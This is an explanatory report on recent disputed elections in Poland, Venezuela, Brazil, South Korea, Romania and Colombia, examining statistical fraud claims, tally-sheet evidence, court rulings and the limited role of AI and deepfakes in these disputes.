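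The electoral commission itself had found eleven swaps, nine in Nawrocki's favor and two in Trzaskowski's. The imbalance looked bad, and the commission criticized it sharply, but Trzaskowski's supporters had done most of the searching and had little reason to look for errors that helped him.

### Kontek's suspicious commissions

Krzysztof Kontek, a statistician at the Warsaw School of Economics, argued that the known errors were a small part of the problem. According to WBJ's *Polish Statistician Flags Election Irregularities in Runoff Vote Analysis*, he flagged 1,482 commissions and estimated that between 315,000 and 458,000 ballots had wrongly favored Nawrocki. The upper estimate exceeds Nawrocki's margin. But even the lower one averages over 200 ballots per flagged commission, and the median commission nationwide had about 558 valid votes.

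Batorski, Flis and Szulc (2025), in *Fałszerstwa czy fałszywe alarmy?* ("Fraud or false alarms?"), explain how the method worked. Kontek sorted commissions by postal code into groups, mostly of 10 to 16, and assumed that neighbors would vote alike. He then scored each commission by

*k* = (*x* − *m*) / MAD

where *x* is, for example, Nawrocki's share at that commission and *m* is the median share in its group. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of spread. To find it, take each commission's distance from the group's median, ignore the sign, and find the median of those distances. Kontek treated a score above a threshold of 2, 2.5 or 3 as an anomaly and called 3 the conservative choice.

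In a small group, the score depends heavily on a few neighboring commissions. Suppose Nawrocki's percentages at eleven honest commissions are 38, 41, 44, 45, 45, 46, 46, 47, 48, 50 and 51. The median is 46 and the MAD is 2. If the postal boundary ran one street further over, so that two commissions with 46% replaced those with 38% and 41%, the median would still be 46 but the MAD would fall to 1.

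| | MAD | Score of the commission with 50% | Score of the commission with 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grouping | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second grouping | 1 | 4 | 5 |

At the threshold of 3, the second grouping turns two ordinary commissions into anomalies, although their votes are the same in both groupings. The commission with 38% in the first grouping is further from its neighbors, with a score of −4. Kontek's method would have ignored that commission because the method searched only for anomalies in Nawrocki's favor.

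The threshold of three median absolute deviations was also less strict than it looked. In a bell-shaped distribution, it equals about two standard deviations, and about 2% of honest commissions would exceed it on the high side, giving almost 700 false alarms nationwide. Kontek also flagged any commission that failed even one of four tests, which adds more false alarms.

More than half of the flags came from a test he called "flip", which flagged any commission that Nawrocki won in a group where Trzaskowski had the higher median share. Batorski and colleagues give the example of nine commissions where Nawrocki has 45, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 52, 53 and 54% of the vote. His median is 49%, so the test flags all four commissions that Nawrocki won, including the one with 51%.

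Neighbors also vote differently for ordinary reasons. Two commissions in Kraków share a school building. In the 2023 parliamentary election, the one covering older housing split 347 to 332 between the two main parties, while the one covering new terraced houses split 307 to 161. Bartoszek (2025), in *Analyzing MAD analysis of Poland's 2025 presidential elections*, adds that Kontek's groupings were not public and that nobody had tested the method on past elections. Testing it on the 2020 results would have shown how many "anomalies" a less disputed election produces.

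Better statistical methods did find real errors. Batorski and colleagues predicted each commission's run-off result from its own first-round votes, without assuming anything about neighboring commissions. Their model flagged 138 commissions, with Kraków's commission 95 at the top of the list. The model predicted 1,133 votes for Trzaskowski there, one more than his true total. Of the 138 commissions, 89 had more votes for Trzaskowski than predicted and 49 had more for Nawrocki.

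Adam Bodnar, who was both justice minister and prosecutor general, asked the Supreme Court to order ballot inspections at 1,472 commissions and called Kontek's method "scientifically verifiable" (Notes from Poland, 2025). The court refused, holding that the law allows an inspection only where someone has shown an irregularity at a particular commission, and that a statistical analysis is not enough. Jakub Kubajek, a data analyst, calculated that even if about 1,500 commissions had all made errors in Nawrocki's favor, the shift would be around 27,000 votes.

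This rule protects the result from challenges based on weak statistics, but it can also leave errors uncorrected. A voter has to show that a commission made a mistake before anyone will open its ballots, and opening the ballots is usually the only way to show it.

Prosecutors then inspected ballots on their own authority. They chose 250 commissions, nearly all of them with a model by the sociologist Jacek Haman that also compared the two rounds. Notes from Poland (2025) gives the results:

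| Finding | Commissions |
|---|---|
| No discrepancy | 166 |
| Some votes for Trzaskowski counted for Nawrocki | 42 |
| Some votes for Nawrocki counted for Trzaskowski | 34 |
| Only valid ballots wrongly treated as invalid | 8 |

Sixteen of the commissions had swapped the two candidates' results. Overall, Nawrocki had 1,538 votes too many and Trzaskowski 1,541 too few, so the corrections came to less than 1% of the margin.

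In *Statistical Detection of Errors/Fraud in Announced Election Results*, Haman notes that the recount was a rare chance to test such a model against actual ballots. About a third of the flagged commissions had errors, so the model's flags were useful for finding mistakes but did not prove them. He adds that prosecutors did not recount any commission the model had passed, so there is no direct measure of how many errors it missed.

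That gap matters a little more than the small net error suggests. Moving six votes from Trzaskowski to Nawrocki at each of Poland's 32,000 commissions would have produced the whole margin, and no search for outliers would detect it. Batorski and colleagues concede that official results cannot rule out such a scheme but consider it extremely improbable, because more than a quarter of a million people took part in the count. They are surely right, but a random sample of ballots would have answered doubters better than an argument about probability. Based on the ballot-polling figures given earlier, roughly 19,000 ballots would typically have been enough to confirm a margin of this size.

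### Fifty thousand copies of one complaint

Poland's Supreme Court received 55,274 complaints about the presidential election and had 30 days to rule. Of the complaints, 49,527 had the same text. Lepiarz (2025), in *Were there irregularities in Poland's presidential election?*, traces the complaint campaign to Roman Giertych, a lawmaker from the governing party who put a form online for anyone to fill in. The form alleged fraud in general terms and asked for a nationwide recount.

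In a separate order, Poland's Supreme Court (2025) combined the copies of Giertych's complaint into a single case. It had done the same with 139,391 identical complaints in 1995, which accused Aleksander Kwaśniewski of lying about his education, and with 4,085 in 2020. Giertych's form had space for a signature but not for a printed name, and more than 15,000 people submitted it without legibly identifying themselves. The court upheld 22 complaints in total, mostly about specific commissions or voters, and ruled that none of the violations had affected the outcome.

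The judges held that repeating an allegation does not make it stronger. This is fair, since one accurate complaint about Kraków's commission 95 mattered more than 49,527 general ones. But Bodnar accused the court of dismissing almost 50,000 people without properly considering their complaints, and a citizen who signed the form in good faith might well have agreed.

The court could work so quickly because the copies were easy to recognize. If Giertych had offered a chatbot instead of a form, it could have asked for each person's name and polling station, looked up the results, and written a different complaint every time. It would also have had to find or invent evidence about each station, because the law requires a complaint to include or point to evidence. Three judges consider each complaint, and 18 judges signed the final resolution, so each of the 18 would have had to read about 275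 complaints a day to get through 49,527 separate ones in 30 days. The judges could have used AI to group complaints that made the same point, but they would have had to defend the grouping to people who believed their own case was different.

Many Poles had another reason to doubt the ruling. The previous Law and Justice government had created the chamber that decides election cases, and politicians had gained influence over the body that nominates its judges. The European Court of Human Rights held that the chamber was not a "tribunal established by law". Twenty-eight Supreme Court judges from other chambers signed a letter saying the chamber could not issue a valid ruling, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Supreme Court chamber confirms Polish presidential election result* (2025).

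The government's objection was also selective. The same chamber had validated the 2023 election that brought the government to power, and Bodnar, who won a Senate seat in that election, had not protested. His inconsistency suggests that much of the government's opposition came from having lost, just as some US voters' confidence in the count depended on who won, though it does not make the chamber lawful. ODIHR (2025), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, criticized the court's closed hearings and found that doubts about the chamber had reduced trust in the judiciary, but it also described the rulings as well-reasoned.

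Szymon Hołownia, the speaker of parliament, settled the dispute in practice by swearing in Nawrocki on August 6. He belonged to the governing coalition and shared its doubts about the chamber, but he had said he would swear Nawrocki in if the chamber declared the election valid.

AI had no visible part in this dispute. People made the copying errors, Kontek used ordinary statistics, and Giertych used a web form. The only software that caused much argument was an unofficial app that some poll workers used to check voters' certificates, and the court noted that nobody had complained of personally losing a vote because of it. A simple program could have prevented the worst errors by comparing each run-off result with the first round and prompting officials to check again before they went home.

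### Venezuela's tally sheets

On the night of July 28, 2024, Venezuela's electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won a third term with 51.2% of the vote to 44.2% for Edmundo González. It never published results for individual polling stations, although the law required it to, and it blamed a cyberattack for the delay. It gave no evidence of an attack that could explain withholding the results.

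Venezuela's opposition had prepared for a disputed count. Venezuelans vote on machines that print a tally sheet when the polls close, and each party's witness is entitled to a copy. The sheet carries the witnesses' signatures and a QR code containing the totals. Opposition volunteers collected the sheets, sometimes after soldiers or officials had tried to stop them, then scanned them and hid the originals. Within days they had posted more than 80% of the sheets on a website where voters could enter their identity number and see the result from their own machine.

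Outsiders then checked the sheets in several ways. The Associated Press wrote software to decode the QR codes on nearly 24,000 of them, covering 79% of the machines. On those sheets, González had 6.89 million votes and Maduro had 3.13 million. The news agency could not authenticate the sheets itself. If they were genuine, González almost certainly won, because the remaining machines probably held about 2.7 million votes, and he would have won even if all those votes had gone to Maduro. González's official national total was 5.33 million, less than his total on the decoded sheets alone, so either the sheets or the official figures had to be false.

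A team of researchers had also arranged in advance for observers to collect results from a random sample of polling stations. They estimated that González won by about 66% to 31%. This check matters because the opposition could in theory have held back sheets that favored Maduro but could not choose the random sample. A panel of UN experts invited by the electoral council examined a small number of the published sheets and found that they had all the security features of the originals. The Carter Center, an American group that the council had also invited to observe, concluded that the election was not democratic and later showed original sheets to the Organization of American States.

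The official figures contained an anomaly of their own. The council first reported 5,150,092 votes for Maduro and 4,445,978 for González, out of 10,058,774. Multiplying the total by exactly 51.2% and 44.2% gives

10,058,774 × 0.512 = 5,150,092.3

10,058,774 × 0.442 = 4,445,978.1

Both counts match the rounded percentages to the nearest vote. In an election of this size, a tenth of a percentage point is about 10,000 votes, so a real count would match a rounded percentage this exactly about once in 10,000 times, and two counts would both do so about once in 100 million. Somebody almost certainly started with the percentages and calculated the votes from them.

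This argument is much better than Kontek's or those from the US in 2020 because it does not depend on assumptions about how people vote. An honest count has no tendency to fall on a round percentage in any country or neighborhood. However, an official who had only the total and the rounded percentages could have worked backward to produce figures for a press conference. The anomaly therefore shows only that the council did not announce real counts. The tally sheets are needed to show that Maduro lost.

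Maduro's allies called the sheets forgeries. To fake them, the opposition would have had to invent tens of thousands of consistent results and signatures almost overnight, in a form that local witnesses and voters would recognize. The government could also have easily exposed a forgery by publishing a few hundred sheets that differed, since it had the machines' records and its own party's witnesses were entitled to the same sheets. Instead, the supreme court, which Maduro's allies controlled, reviewed the material in private and confirmed his victory on August 22 without releasing the numbers.

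Rejecting Venezuela's official result was therefore the better-supported view, even for someone who disliked González. Polish officials published every commission's result, so people who doubted the count could identify the specific commissions where votes appeared to have been swapped. Authorities who opened the ballots found errors favoring each candidate and corrected the totals. The Venezuelan council withheld the evidence that would have vindicated it if its announcement had been true. Its loss of legitimacy was justified, and a campaign to restore trust in it would have misled people.

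Software helped the opposition organize and publish the sheets, but reading a QR code does not require AI. Some Venezuelan journalists did use AI-generated presenters to deliver the news, so that the police could not tell who was reporting it. Today, AI could read the creased or blurred sheets that the Associated Press's program could not, about 4% of those it downloaded. AI could also help a government like Maduro's publish thousands of realistic fake sheets, leaving foreigners to argue about which set was real. Voters and witnesses who had seen the originals could identify the fakes, but only for their own machines. If each machine added a digital signature that anyone could verify when it printed its sheet, that would be a stronger defense than relying on the sheet's appearance.

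González did not take office, despite proof that he had won. The published sheets gave citizens a number they could all see, and large protests followed, as Fearon's model would predict. But the army stayed loyal to Maduro, and the authorities arrested about 2,000 people. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began his new term in January 2025. Maduro held power until US forces seized him a year later, and his vice president, rather than González, then took over.

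## Claims that led to action against a result in Brazil, South Korea and Romania

False claims about vote counting were part of the reason a mob entered Brazil's Congress in January 2023 and soldiers entered South Korea's election commission in December 2024. Three days later, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election because it concluded that unlawful campaigning had distorted the vote, although nobody had shown that the count was wrong. The judges mentioned AI among their reasons.

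### Brazil's voting machines

Brazilians have voted on electronic machines nationwide since 2000. When the polls close, each machine prints its totals, and officials post the printout at the polling station so that parties can check the addition. But the machines keep no paper record of individual votes, so losers cannot ask for a hand count. Officials instead test a sample of machines on election day by entering known votes and checking that the totals match.

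Jair Bolsonaro attacked Brazil's electronic voting machines even after he won the presidency in 2018. He said he had won outright in the first round and that fraud had forced him into a runoff, but he never produced evidence. De Icaza, who runs election observation at the Organization of American States (OAS), argues in *The Election Fraud Epidemic* (2026) that winners increasingly make fraud claims too, and that they use them to weaken the bodies that oversee elections.

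In 2021, Bolsonaro's allies proposed a constitutional amendment requiring voting machines to print each vote. Deputies voted 229 to 218 in favor, but the proposal failed because an amendment needs 308 votes. The demand was reasonable in itself, and some computer scientists who trusted the results had made it for years. Bolsonaro, however, threatened that there might be no election without printed votes. In July 2022 he told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that the machines were unreliable.

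Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Jair Bolsonaro in October 2022 with 50.9% of the vote. It was the closest presidential race since the return of democracy in the 1980s, according to the Guyana Inquirer's *Flavio Bolsonaro enters Brazil’s 2026 presidential race with father’s nod*. Jair Bolsonaro did not concede, and his supporters blocked highways and camped outside army bases, asking the army to intervene.

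On November 22, Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked the Superior Electoral Court to void the runoff votes from about 279,000 older machines, 59% of the total. The activity logs of these machines all showed the same identification number instead of a unique one. The party argued that nobody could verify the votes, and calculated that Bolsonaro had won 51% on the remaining machines. The fault was real, but it did not affect the votes, and officials could identify each machine by other codes. The 51% was also weak evidence that Bolsonaro had won, because officials had not spread the newer machines evenly across the country.

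Alexandre de Moraes, the court's president, pointed out that the same machines had recorded the first-round votes, which gave the Liberal Party 99 seats in the lower house, more than any other party. He gave the party 24 hours to challenge those votes too. It declined, so on November 23 he rejected the petition and fined the party's coalition 22.9 million reais (about $4.3 million) for litigating in bad faith. A fine that large exceeds anything AI could save in legal fees. Two allied parties said they had never agreed to the petition, and he released them from the fine.

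The ruling did not persuade the people in the camps. On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential offices in Brasília. The transfer of power was already complete, so they could not interrupt it as rioters in Washington had interrupted the electoral vote count on January 6, 2021. Many hoped that disorder would make the army take over, but it did not, and police cleared the buildings that evening.

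Courts have since convicted hundreds of the rioters. The electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030 over the meeting with the ambassadors. In September 2025, a Supreme Court panel convicted him of plotting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The evidence included a draft decree for taking control of the electoral court. The former heads of the army and air force also testified that he had discussed such plans with them and that they had refused. RTÉ reported in November 2025 that the Supreme Court had ordered him to begin his sentence and that his lawyers were appealing to the full court.

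One of the panel's five judges, Luiz Fux, voted to acquit Bolsonaro, partly because he thought the panel lacked jurisdiction. Moraes led the case even though the alleged plot included a plan to kill him, which gave Bolsonaro's supporters a fair reason to question the trial, however strong the evidence was. The panel also convicted Carlos Rocha, whose institute had prepared the technical report behind the party's petition. A bad-faith report can do great harm, but the conviction may make honest critics of the voting machines more cautious.

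Generative AI played no noticeable part in these events. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the runoff.

### Brazil accepts the 2026 result

Jair Bolsonaro could not run in 2026, so his son Flávio, a senator, ran instead. Flávio led the first round with about 47% to Lula's 45% but lost the October 25 runoff, 48.21% to 51.79%. According to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026), he said it was "impossible" to recognize the result and called for the election's annulment.

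His complaint concerned voting hours. Heavy rain and a shortage of buses had made it hard for some people to vote. At 5:01 p.m., as the polls were closing, Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin extended voting by two hours, but stations that had already closed did not reopen. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) describes chaos at some polling places that evening. MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case* (2026) explains that Zanin, who had once been Lula's lawyer, acted on a request from Lula's coalition. But Strickland's *Lula e Flávio pediram ao TSE prorrogação da votação* (2026) reports that both campaigns had asked for more time that day. Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign wanted it for places affected by rain, floods and power cuts.

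The complaint had some merit. Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, reports that the electoral prosecutor's office opposed the extension, though its opinion arrived too late, and that several lawyers told the BBC the order had no legal basis. The electoral court also began publishing partial results at 5 p.m., when some people could still vote.

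However, the order affected very few votes. Jornal de Brasília's *Só 0,03% do total de votos foram registrados após as 17h* (2026) reports about 34,300 votes after 5 p.m., while Shalders's *Urnas registraram só 5 mil votos após as 17h* (2026) reports about 5,000, on 7,300 machines. Lula won by 4.43 million votes. According to Capoccia, the Electoral Code voids votes cast outside the set hours and requires a new national vote if this affects more than half of all votes. Even if a court had voided every vote on those 7,300 machines, it would have affected about 1.5% of the roughly half a million machines in use.

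Flávio Bolsonaro also said he would never know how many votes he could have had if every station had stayed open. A generous estimate assumes that the 7,300 machines recorded all 34,300 late votes, which is fewer than five each. At that rate, half a million machines would have recorded about 2.3 million, and Lula would still have won even if all of them had gone to his opponent.

Flávio Bolsonaro soon had few allies in the dispute. Terra's *Centrão reconhece vitória de Lula e isola Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) describes center parties hurrying to congratulate Lula. Kassio Nunes Marques, the electoral court's president, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, said the day after the vote that the extension had not changed the result. Experts interviewed for Brasil de Fato's *Sem amparo legal, pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição* (2026) saw no legal basis for annulment.

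That evening the Liberal Party recognized the result but still wanted answers about the vote, according to Aquino's *PL, partido de Flávio Bolsonaro, reconhece resultado da eleição* (2026). Valdemar Costa Neto, who had also led the party when it filed the 2022 petition, signed the party's note.

Xinhua's *Flavio Bolsonaro drops bid to annul Brazil's presidential runoff* (2026) reports that lawyers and allies persuaded the candidate to stop seeking annulment. He planned instead to ask the electoral court to disqualify Lula for abusing political and economic power during the campaign, an established type of case in Brazil. He still did not concede. Kahn's *Bolsonaro's party accepts Brazil election defeat, but he refuses to concede* (2026) notes that Donald Trump called the vote "rigged" without offering evidence.

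The OAS sent 179 observers, who found that the official data matched what they had collected (Areias, 2026, *OEA reconhece integridade do resultado das eleições no Brasil*). Such a comparison can reveal an altered total, but without a paper record it cannot show that a machine registered each vote as the voter intended. Two weeks after the runoff, Supreme Court justice Gilmar Mendes was still answering fraud claims and citing audits in every state (The Rio Times, 2026, *Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims*).

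Campaigns and their supporters often used AI in 2026, mostly to win votes. In July an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro addressed his party's convention, where the law barred Bolsonaro himself from speaking. The Brazilian Report quotes the avatar as saying he had been "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision". According to AP (2026), the electoral court voted 4–3 not to punish Bolsonaro's son, on the grounds that the convention was a private event. But the court also adopted a broad definition of deepfakes for political advertising.

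Bortolon (2026) found in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* that TikTok videos of AI-generated "voters" announcing their choice for president had 7.4 million views by August. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) identifies fake endorsements as the most frequent use of AI in the campaign. After the first round, OAS observers criticized false stories about the voting machines and the lack of consistent rules on AI images of people barred from politics, according to NovoEste's *OEA elogia eleição no Brasil, mas aponta preocupação com desinformação* (2026). Flávio Bolsonaro, however, cited a genuine court order as his reason for rejecting the result.

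### Soldiers at South Korea's election commission

South Koreans vote on paper ballots, which machines sort and election workers count in front of party observers. In April 2020 the Democratic Party won a parliamentary election by a landslide. Min Kyung-wook, a conservative who lost his seat by fewer than 3,000 votes, said somebody had added fake early ballots.

His supporters' best-known claim of an anomaly was that the two main parties had split the early vote about 63 to 36 in Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi province. But these three areas make up one metropolitan region, and large groups of voters with similar politics often have similar vote shares. The election commission replied that only 17 of the country's 253 districts had that split.

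Conservative YouTube channels kept repeating the claims and earned money from them, although many conservative politicians rejected them. Losing candidates and voters filed more than 100 lawsuits. The Supreme Court recounted the ballots in Min's district and found no evidence of fraud, but it did not rule until July 2022. That was more than two years after the vote, and the legal limit is 180 days.

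Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, won South Korea's presidency in March 2022 by 0.7 percentage points. The following year, the country's intelligence service tested the computers of the election commission that had run the vote. It found that hackers could get into them and that one password was "12345". The commission answered that changing a result would take many insiders and that the paper ballots would expose the change. In April 2024 the opposition won another large majority in parliament.

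At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, Yoon declared martial law. Soldiers reached the election commission's offices within minutes. About 300 went to its buildings that night, and some photographed its servers. Prosecutors say officers had also planned to detain about 30 of its employees. Lawmakers climbed fences to get past the police and soldiers around parliament, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

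Yoon did not mention election fraud when he declared martial law. Nine days later, he said he had sent the troops to inspect the election commission's systems. He had other motives, since the opposition had cut his budget and impeached several of his officials, so the fraud claims may have been partly a pretext. But the soldiers reached the commission too soon after the declaration for the claims to have been an afterthought.

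The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025. The judges held that suspicions of fraud did not justify sending soldiers into the election commission without a warrant. They noted that the commission had fixed most of the weaknesses before the 2024 election, let the public watch camera footage of stored ballots, and added a hand check to the count. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

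The fraud claims outlasted Yoon's presidency. In January 2025, a website reported that soldiers had caught 99 Chinese spies at an election commission building. The US military in South Korea called the report entirely false. Days later, a crowd smashed its way into a Seoul court that had approved Yoon's detention. In May, he watched a documentary alleging election fraud at a cinema. Early voting that month in the election to replace him gave believers new incidents to cite, because some voters carried ballots out of a polling station and a poll worker voted in her husband's name. The conservative candidate nevertheless conceded.

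The YouTube channels did not need AI to spread these claims, since a presenter talking to a camera was enough. An AI detector would not have helped the commission either, because its critics mostly relied on ballots, vote totals and a security report that were all real.

### Romania cancels an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024. He received 22.9% of the vote and declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. Elena Lasconi, a center-right reformer, came second, 2,740 votes ahead of the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2.

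Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified files from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and influencers who had promoted Georgescu without labeling their videos as political advertising. According to the files, one TikTok user had paid others about $381,000 in a month, and there had been more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The files suggested that a state was behind some of this activity and described Russian methods, but they did not prove that Russia was responsible.

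On December 6, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff. In Ruling No. 32, the judges wrote that the main problems were the manipulation of votes and the loss of equal opportunity for candidates, through the non-transparent and unlawful use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" and through undeclared funding. They did not identify an AI system or an AI-generated video, or estimate how many votes either had changed. Their more specific points concerned unlabeled advertising, the way platforms had favored one candidate's material, and his claim to have spent nothing.

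The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published criteria for such decisions in January 2025. It did not judge the Romanian case, but its criteria can be compared with the ruling:

| Venice Commission criterion | The ruling of December 6 |
|---|---|
| Cancel only as a last resort, if violations may have affected the outcome | The judges said the violations had distorted the vote, but gave no estimate |
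| Establish the facts clearly, and do not rely on classified intelligence alone | They relied heavily on files declassified two days earlier |
| Let the parties present their views and evidence | The court acted on its own initiative and did not hear Georgescu |
| Give reasons and decide in good time | It published reasons and ruled two days before the runoff |

The commission accepted that unlawful online campaigning and hidden funding, including from abroad, could justify annulment. It also warned that their effects are particularly hard to prove.

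There is a better case for annulment than the court gave in its thin ruling. A campaign as large as Georgescu's almost certainly cost money, and voters had a right to know who was paying for it. A tiny effect on the vote could also have decided whether Lasconi or Ciolacu reached the runoff. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so he would have missed the runoff if about one in six of his voters had stayed at home. If the judges had waited, Romania might have had a president whose election they later found unlawful.

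However, more than two million people had voted for Georgescu, and no one showed that any of them had voted unwillingly. Lasconi opposed the annulment although she was due to face him. Part of the evidence also soon looked weaker, when the investigative website Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, to which Iohannis had belonged, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns described in the files. The party said that others had altered the campaign without its consent. Judges who can cancel an election on such evidence could also do so for bad reasons. In Guatemala in 2023, as de Icaza describes, state institutions alleged fraud without evidence and tried to annul the vote that Bernardo Arévalo had won.

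Romania's annulment was probably defensible as a response to illegal funding, but the court did not show that AI had compromised the vote. It would have done better to name the violations precisely, hear Georgescu, and mention AI only if it could say what AI had done.

In March 2025, election officials barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld their decision. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed him, won the first round in May with 41%, but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 53.6% to 46.4%. Simion conceded that night. Two days later he asked the court to annul the result because of foreign interference, and said the reasons were the same as for the December annulment. That earlier ruling had made it easier to ask, but his request lacked solid evidence, and the judges unanimously rejected it.

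### Blaming AI for a defeat

Abelardo de la Espriella, a right-wing lawyer, narrowly beat the governing party's candidate, Iván Cepeda, in Colombia's presidential runoff in June 2026. The outgoing president, Gustavo Petro, blamed AI in an interview with the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. According to Crónica Viva's *Colombia* (2026), he said that many people had spent tens of millions of dollars to "invade" the country with AI tools, and he named Trump, Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, Argentina's president Javier Milei and a former president of Honduras. The OECD's *Colombian President Accuses Foreign Leaders of Using AI to Influence Elections* is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. It classifies this as a hazard rather than an incident because Petro's statements lacked direct evidence.

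Petro also made a separate claim that software had changed the count. After the first round, he alleged "algorithmic manipulation" at 5,300 polling tables, although Cepeda accepted the result, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Petro, el único que no reconoce resultado de la primera vuelta presidencial* (2026). On the night of the runoff, he said that nobody could be proclaimed president, according to CNN Chile's *Petro acusa vulneración del software electoral y posible intervención extranjera* (2026). In July he blamed algorithms run from a server in Los Angeles, as Montañez Romero's *Denuncia Petro fraude electoral en presidenciales de Colombia* (2026) reports. He then sued to annul the election, as El Ciudadano's *Petro Takes Legal Action Against De La Espriella's Election* (2026) describes. By August he was saying that someone had altered seven million votes and that Cepeda had won, claims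 that Diario Junio's *Petro brinda detalles de fraude electoral algorítmico para imponer un presidente ilegítimo* (2026) presents sympathetically.

The claim about the count is fairly easy to test. Poll workers write each table's results on a paper form called the E-14. A table serves at most a few hundred people, so altering seven million votes would leave mismatches between the forms and the official totals at many thousands of tables. Petro's allies could publish those forms beside the totals, as Venezuela's opposition did with its tally sheets.

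Petro had also asked for an audit of the software and for the forms' hashes and time stamps, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Petro reafirma una vez más en que hubo fraude* (2026). A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so hashes would show whether anyone had replaced a form after officials uploaded it. The requests were sensible, but refusing them would not prove fraud, and neither do his posts, as Metro World News' *¿Fraude o presión política en Colombia?* (2026) points out.

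The claim that AI persuaded voters is much harder to test. Suppose AI-made videos reached 100,000 of the 400,000 voters in Pratt's race against Healy and led 1% of those viewers to switch from Healy to Pratt. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so these 1,000 switches would account for Pratt's entire lead of 2,000. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to detect a one-point effect reliably, and nobody can randomly assign who saw the videos once the election is over. Comparing viewers with non-viewers is misleading, because platforms show Pratt's videos mainly to people who already like her.

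*Deepfake decide eleição?* (Braun, 2026) describes a deepfake from Ireland's 2025 presidential race in which the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, appeared to withdraw days before the vote. She won with 63% of the vote, but the deepfake may still have reduced her share.

Petro offered none of the evidence needed for a convincing case that AI decided an election. Such a case would start with payment records and platform data showing who ran the AI campaign and how many real voters saw it. It would also need an estimate of how many of those voters changed their vote because of it, perhaps from a large experiment with the same material or a comparison with places where a technical fault kept it from appearing. That number, minus the votes changed by the other side's AI, would have to exceed the margin of victory.

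Even such proof might not justify a new election, because people who change their minds after watching a legal advertisement have still made a choice, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The Venice Commission's criteria require violations of the law, such as secret foreign funding. Without that requirement, any loser could demand a new election, because nearly every campaign now uses AI. After his victory in 2026, Lula said he had defeated foreign interference carried out through digital platforms. If he had lost, he could have cited the same interference as a reason to reject the result.

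### Who ended the disputes

| Dispute | Who ended it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, petition to void votes, 2022 | President of the electoral court | 1 day from filing |
| Brazil, demand for annulment, 2026 | The candidate's lawyers and allies | 1 day from the vote |
| South Korea, Min's lawsuit over the 2020 vote | Supreme Court | 27 months from the vote |
| South Korea, martial law, 2024 | Parliament | About 6 hours |
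| Romania, presidential election, 2024 | Constitutional Court, then voters in a rerun | 12 days to annul, almost 6 months to elect a president |
| Romania, Simion's request, 2025 | Constitutional Court | 2 days from filing |

Quick rulings did not always calm the losing side. Moraes rejected the Brazilian petition within a day, and the riot followed less than seven weeks later. In 2026 the Liberal Party itself accepted the defeat, and no comparable attack had followed by early November. The party's decision may not have been the main reason there was no attack, because Lula's margin was twice as large as in 2022 and his opponents had seen what happened to Jair Bolsonaro.

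When the presidents of Brazil and South Korea tried to use force, courts acted too late to stop them but later punished them both. The heads of Brazil's army and air force refused to join a coup, and South Korea's lawmakers reached their chamber in time to vote to end martial law.

Courts can settle claims about a count quickly if the paper records survive and the judges are willing to examine them. Claims about hidden influence over voters take longer to investigate than most election calendars allow. Romanian prosecutors did not set out their main evidence of Russian involvement until September 2025, nine months after the annulment and four months after Dan took office.

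## Experiments on fraud claims, fake evidence and corrections

Nobody can say how many of Jair Bolsonaro's supporters would have accepted the result of Brazil's 2022 election if he had not attacked the voting machines, because the election can't be rerun without those attacks. Experiments can answer such questions on a small scale. Researchers show a fraud claim to some randomly chosen people and something harmless to others, then ask everyone the same questions. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the claim caused the difference.

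These experiments lack realism. Participants are mostly paid members of online survey panels, and they usually answer within minutes of reading. They report an attitude but do not have to decide whether to concede, sign a canvass or join a crowd.

Researchers often give the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.15 standard deviations takes someone from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. A fall of one standard deviation would take the same person to the 16th.

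### Eight tweets about fraud

After the 2018 US midterms, Donald Trump and several other prominent Republicans alleged fraud while officials were still counting votes. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) used these politicians' actual tweets in an experiment. In December 2018 and January 2019, 4,283 Americans saw either non-political tweets, four fraud tweets, eight fraud tweets, or four fraud tweets followed by four corrections from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and the *New York Times*. They then answered seven questions, such as whether officials had managed the count fairly, and the researchers combined the answers into one score for confidence in elections.

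| Tweets shown | Everyone | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
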